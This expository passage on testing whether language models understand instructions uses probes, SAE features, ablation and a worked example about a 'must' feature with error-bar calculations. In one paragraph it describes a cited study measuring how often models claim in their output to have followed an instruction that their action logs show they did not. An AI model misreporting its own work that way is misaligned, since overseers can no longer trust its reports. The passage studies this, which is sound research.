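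Zeng (2025) found in *Who is In Charge?* that models represent conflicts between system and user instructions separately from conflicts involving social cues, such as an appeal to authority. Steering with vectors built from the social cues made models follow instructions more, whichever role the instructions came from, so this general increase in obedience doesn't help a model decide whom to obey.

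Replies rarely reveal whether a model noticed the conflict. Using a keyword count, Laddha and colleagues found that at most 2.9% of replies that chose a side mentioned the conflict or hedged about it. Gemma-3-27B was an exception in the Balp-Straffon experiment, commenting on the conflict in 34% of replies. But a model can recognise a conflict without resolving it correctly. Putting a requirement in Gemma's system prompt made almost no difference to which side it followed, possibly because its template has no separate system role.

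### When a model represents an instruction but doesn't obey it

Replies alone don't show whether a model missed an instruction or represented it and did something else, which is the best argument for looking at activations. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, harmful requests that the model accepted still produced hidden states like those for other harmful requests. Someone who looked only at the replies would have concluded that the model hadn't recognised them as harmful. Clearer wording may help if the model missed the instruction, but probably won't if the failure comes later.

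Work on robots gives some evidence that representation and behaviour are linked. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) compares two models that control a robot, one of which had extra training in following instructions. It uses a probe to predict the object named in the instruction from the model's activations on the first camera image. The robot was more likely to carry out instructions with higher probe scores, even after controlling for which model was used. The analysis covered 36 instructions, and some may have been easier both to represent and to carry out.

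The main argument against using activations as evidence of understanding is that they may reflect only the prompt's wording. If a probe detects "French" in a prompt that the model answers in English, the model may have represented the request and ignored it, or the probe may have detected only the word. This concern is serious because, in the studies above, the compliance direction moved when only the phrasing changed, the Urdu direction promoted "Pakistan", and a description of the prompt predicted most outcomes of a conflict without any activations.

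A model's activations can also change with the instruction without much effect on its behaviour. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) notes that a robot model's activations can respond to a change in the instruction, while the model can still do much of the task from its camera images without any instruction.

On balance, the objection defeats most claims based on a probe alone, but it is weaker against claims based on interventions. A detector for harmful-sounding words wouldn't explain why adding the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer about a cake. If a hidden state makes a model name an animal's colour in a prompt that no longer mentions colour, that state must contain more than the fact that the word appeared.

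### What would justify saying "understood"

Behavioural evidence that a model understood an instruction needs to come from prompts that separate the instruction's meaning from its words. These should include the rewordings, negation and limited scope in the definition of comprehension, as well as a prompt where the same sentence appears in a document the model is only meant to summarise. Results need to be reported separately for each kind of prompt. If a test has 80 direct requests for French, 10 negated ones and 10 quoted ones, a model that replies in French whenever it sees the word "French" would score 80% overall but zero on the negated and quoted requests.

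The investigator should also check what the model did rather than rely on its own report. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) measures the difference between the two for instructions about how to carry out a task. It takes the share of sessions in which the model's output states that it followed the instruction and subtracts the share in which the log of its actions shows that it did. If the output states compliance in 90% of sessions and the log shows it in 35%, the gap is 55 percentage points.

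A model may understand an instruction even if it fails the task once. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) points out that a model often fails a task and then does it consistently after a small change to the request. Failure across many wordings is much stronger evidence that the model didn't understand.

The causal part tests whether an activation affects the behaviour. An investigator could copy the hidden states at the end of "Reply in German." into the same position in "Reply in French.", at several layers at once, and see whether the replies switch to German. The effect should also appear with wordings that weren't used to choose the layers. Copying from "She teaches German." or making a random change of the same size should have much less effect. Replacing the hidden states in "Reply in French." with their average over unrelated instructions should make French replies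 less common.

If a model passes the behavioural tests, it is reasonable to say that it understood this kind of instruction, in the sense that its behaviour followed the instruction's meaning. Showing that a particular activation contributed to that behaviour also requires the causal results. Neither result would settle the philosophical dispute over what "understanding" means. Some people hold that a system trained only on text lacks true understanding because nothing connects its words to the world. *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2025) instead defines understanding as reliable inference under constraints, which a model could in principle demonstrate.

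## A worked example: a large value on the word "must"

In this invented example, a developer gives a chat model the prompt "Summarise the report. You must not mention prices.", followed by a sales report. An SAE feature labelled "obligation" has an activation of 38 on "must", while its 99.9th-percentile activation over a large corpus is 31. The developer wants to know whether the 38 is evidence that the model understood the instruction.

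### What the feature responds to

The norm of the token's hidden state is 1.1 times the median at that layer, so the token isn't a spike. The developer then measures the same feature on other texts.

| Text | Activation |
|---|---|
| The original prompt, on "must" | 38 |
| Ten words about as common as "must" | 0.4 on average |
| "It must have rained.", on "must" | 29 |
| "The streets are wet, so it must have rained.", on "must" | 28 |
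| "You have to leave out prices." | At most 4 on any token |
| "Do not mention prices." | At most 3 on any token |
| "You must mention prices.", on "must" | 37 |

Frequency doesn't explain the value, since equally common words average only 0.4. But the percentile makes this "must" look more unusual than it is. If "must" makes up about one token in a thousand and the feature detects only that word, most occurrences of "must" could be above the 99.9th percentile.

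The value of 29 on "It must have rained" is only weak evidence that the feature responds to the word, because nothing before "must" rules out obligation, its usual meaning. *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (Başar, Matusevych and colleagues, 2026) cites a count from mostly written American English in which 84% of uses of "must" expressed obligation or a related meaning and 16% expressed an inference. The paper also tests whether a model's hidden states on "must" separate the two senses. On sentences from recordings of mothers and children, GPT-2 classified 26% of the inferences correctly without context and 75% with up to five earlier utterances as context. The sentence about wet streets is therefore the better test, and its value of 28 is almost as high.

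The feature could also represent the necessity that both senses share. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) classes "It must be raining" and "You must upload your homework as a PDF" as equally strong. But a necessity feature should also activate strongly on "You have to leave out prices", where this feature reaches only 4.

The "obligation" label fails the standard that Ma and colleagues applied to reasoning features, because the feature has a high value on a sentence about rain and low values on two rewordings of the instruction. The drop from 38 to 28 suggests that context has some influence, but most of the value comes from the word "must" itself.

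### Testing the "not"

In "You must not mention prices", "not" comes after "must", so it can't have affected the feature's value on "must". We therefore can't tell whether the feature responds to negation by comparing the value of 38 in that sentence with the value of 37 in "You must mention prices". The one-point difference arose because the developer left out "Summarise the report." from the second prompt. With the same opening, both values would be 38.

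The developer therefore has to measure the feature on tokens that come after "not". On "mention", "prices" and the full stop, its activation is at most 3 with or without "not". The developer can also repeat the whole prompt. *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling* (2026) explains that tokens in the second copy can draw on everything in the first. Suppose the feature's activation on the second "must" is 36 whether the repeated instruction forbids prices or requests them. Then the feature doesn't distinguish between the two instructions there either, although the paper also notes that models need further training to make full use of repetition.

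The model could still represent the negation in another feature. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, found such features by comparing sentences like "We will not finish the chapter tonight" with the same sentences without "not". In Gemma-3-4B, one feature was strongly active on the negation words themselves. In Llama-3.1-8B, a feature was active on other words in negated sentences.

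They then added or subtracted each feature's direction while the model translated a sentence. With the Gemma feature, this added or removed the negation in at least 91% of eligible test sentences in each of four languages, while keeping the rest of the meaning. This shows that a model can represent "not" separately from the word before it, though the experiment tested only translation, not whether a model obeys prohibitions.

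### What the model does

The developer now has the model summarise 100 different reports, all containing prices, once under each condition.

| Condition | Summaries that leave out prices |
|---|---|
| "You must not mention prices." | 92 |
| The same prompt, with the feature set to its mean | 91 |
| "Do not mention prices." | 93 |
| No instruction about prices | 35 |
| "You must mention prices." | 4 |

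The mean here is the feature's average over all tokens in the corpus, which is close to zero.

The 92 would be hard to interpret without the fourth row, because a short summary might leave out prices anyway. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of baseline with 194 cards from an Italian version of Taboo, a game in which players describe a word without using certain related words. Gemma-3-4B followed the rules in 91.2% of its descriptions when the prompt listed the forbidden words, and in 34.0% by chance when it didn't.

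The result also depends on what counts as a violation. Candussio and colleagues counted words that share a root with a forbidden word, and these were gpt-oss-20b's only violations when it reasoned before answering. The developer has to decide in advance whether "expensive" counts as mentioning a price.

Asking the model whether the sentence expresses an obligation would be a poor substitute for checking the summaries. Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, asked models this question about everyday sentences that didn't describe obligations. GPT-4o answered yes for 2% of the original sentences and 98% after the researchers added an expression such as "must" or "ought to". People's ratings of obligation also rose, but much less. A model's answer can therefore depend heavily on the same word as the feature does.

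The summaries are better evidence of understanding. The model leaves out prices when told to in either wording, and includes them when told to include them. With "Do not mention prices", it obeys 93 times out of 100 although the feature never exceeds 3, so a low activation doesn't mean that the model failed to understand. The eight failures under the original prompt don't show that it misunderstood, either. Rana argues that a general lack of comprehension doesn't fully explain failures to avoid a forbidden word.

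### How uncertain the one-point difference is

Setting the feature to its mean reduced the number of obedient summaries from 92 to 91. The usual formula for the standard error of a difference, which Miller (2024) sets out in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives:

√(0.92 × 0.08 / 100 + 0.91 × 0.09 / 100) ≈ 0.039, or 3.9 percentage points

The 95% interval is 1 ± 1.96 × 3.9, which runs from a rise of 6.7 points to a drop of 8.7 points. The test therefore showed no clear effect, but it doesn't rule out a drop of nearly 9 points.

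Even this interval is probably a little too narrow. In simulations from *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), 95% intervals for a single model's accuracy, calculated this way from 100 results, contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Newcombe's hybrid score interval, one of the alternatives the paper mentions for comparing two rates, gives a range from a rise of 7.2 points to a drop of 9.2.

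The developer used the same 100 reports in both conditions, so a paired comparison could be more precise. Suppose the model stopped obeying on three reports and started obeying on two others. Miller's formula for paired results then gives a standard error of about 2.2 points and an interval from a rise of 3.4 points to a drop of 5.4. This interval is also rough because only five outcomes changed.

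Detecting a small effect would take many more reports. For an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 92% to 89% without pairing, the developer would need about 1,500 reports per condition:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.92 × 0.08 + 0.89 × 0.11) / 0.03² ≈ 1,500

### The verdict, and two results that would change it

The feature mostly detects the word "must". It doesn't distinguish a command from its opposite, and the ablation gives no good reason to think the model needs the feature to follow the instruction. The summaries are the evidence that the model understood the instruction. They cover two wordings and the opposite request, but not a prohibition that applies to only part of the summary or one that appears in a quoted document.

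Suppose the activation had followed the meaning, reaching 35 on "Do not mention prices" and 36 on "You have to leave out prices", but only 2 on the sentence about wet streets. The label "obligation" would then be much more plausible. The feature would still be high on "You must mention prices", so it could indicate that the text contains an instruction but not what the instruction asks for. If the ablation result stayed the same, we would still have no good evidence that the model uses the feature to obey.

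Now suppose that, with the original activations, ablating the feature by setting it to its mean reduces the number of obedient summaries from 92 to 60. The 95% interval for this 32-point drop is about 21 to 43, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. If an equally large change to another feature leaves the number at 90, general damage to the model is also an unlikely explanation. The feature would then matter for obeying this prompt.

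It would still be wrong to call this an obligation feature, because its value is also high on the sentence about rain. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) argues that researchers shouldn't assign a meaning to a component just because it matters to behaviour, can be decoded and has a reversible effect. They also need matched interventions that test the proposed meaning. Here, the developer could repeat the ablation with "You must mention prices". If the model then left out prices more often, the feature would seem to help it follow instructions containing "must", whatever their content.

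### Wording the result

Each set of results supports a different sentence in a report.

| Result | Justified sentence | Overstated sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Original activations and ablation | "The feature activates mainly on the word 'must', including where it expresses an inference. Setting it to its mean had no clear effect on compliance (a drop of 1 point; 95% interval from a rise of 7 to a drop of 9)." | "The model encodes the obligation not to mention prices." |
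| Activation follows meaning | "The feature activates on instructions in the wordings we tested, but not on 'must' in an inference. We found no clear effect on compliance." | "The model uses this feature to understand instructions." |
| Ablation reduces obedience | "Setting the feature to its mean reduced compliance with 'You must not mention prices' from 92% to 60%." | "This is the obligation feature, and it controls whether the model obeys." |
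| Summaries in the original case | "The model left out prices in 92–93% of summaries when told to, in two wordings, and in 35% without an instruction." | "The high activation on 'must' confirms that the model understood." |

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts interpretability claims by the evidence they need. Observing activations supports verbs such as "activates on" and "predicts". An intervention supports statements about its effect, such as "ablating X degrades Y". The paper treats "represents", "computes" and "controls" as stronger claims, because they can imply that researchers have found the model's actual mechanism and ruled out alternatives.

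A language model, with human oversight, judged that 53.5% of 185 claims in a sample of 50 papers used wording that could imply more than the method supported. Treating conventional phrases more leniently reduced this to 47%. Both percentages are rough because they depend on a model's judgements, and seven models agreed only moderately on how strong the wording was.

Joshi and colleagues classify "encodes" inconsistently. Their coding guide lists it among the strongest verbs, but their checklist for authors uses "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim about association. Readers may also disagree about such verbs, so the developer is safer describing the measurement or intervention directly.

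Authors following the checklist should also list the alternatives they haven't ruled out, the conditions they varied and the cases their claim covers. For the original result, the developer should add that another part of the model may have compensated for the ablated feature, and that the tests covered one model, one SAE and English sales reports.

Nagilla and colleagues describe a real feature that activated most strongly on tokens including "think", "formula", "remember" and "must". They associate it with procedural and evaluative language, but call that interpretation "suggestive rather than definitive" because the feature also responds to common function words. They don't claim that it causes the model's reasoning.
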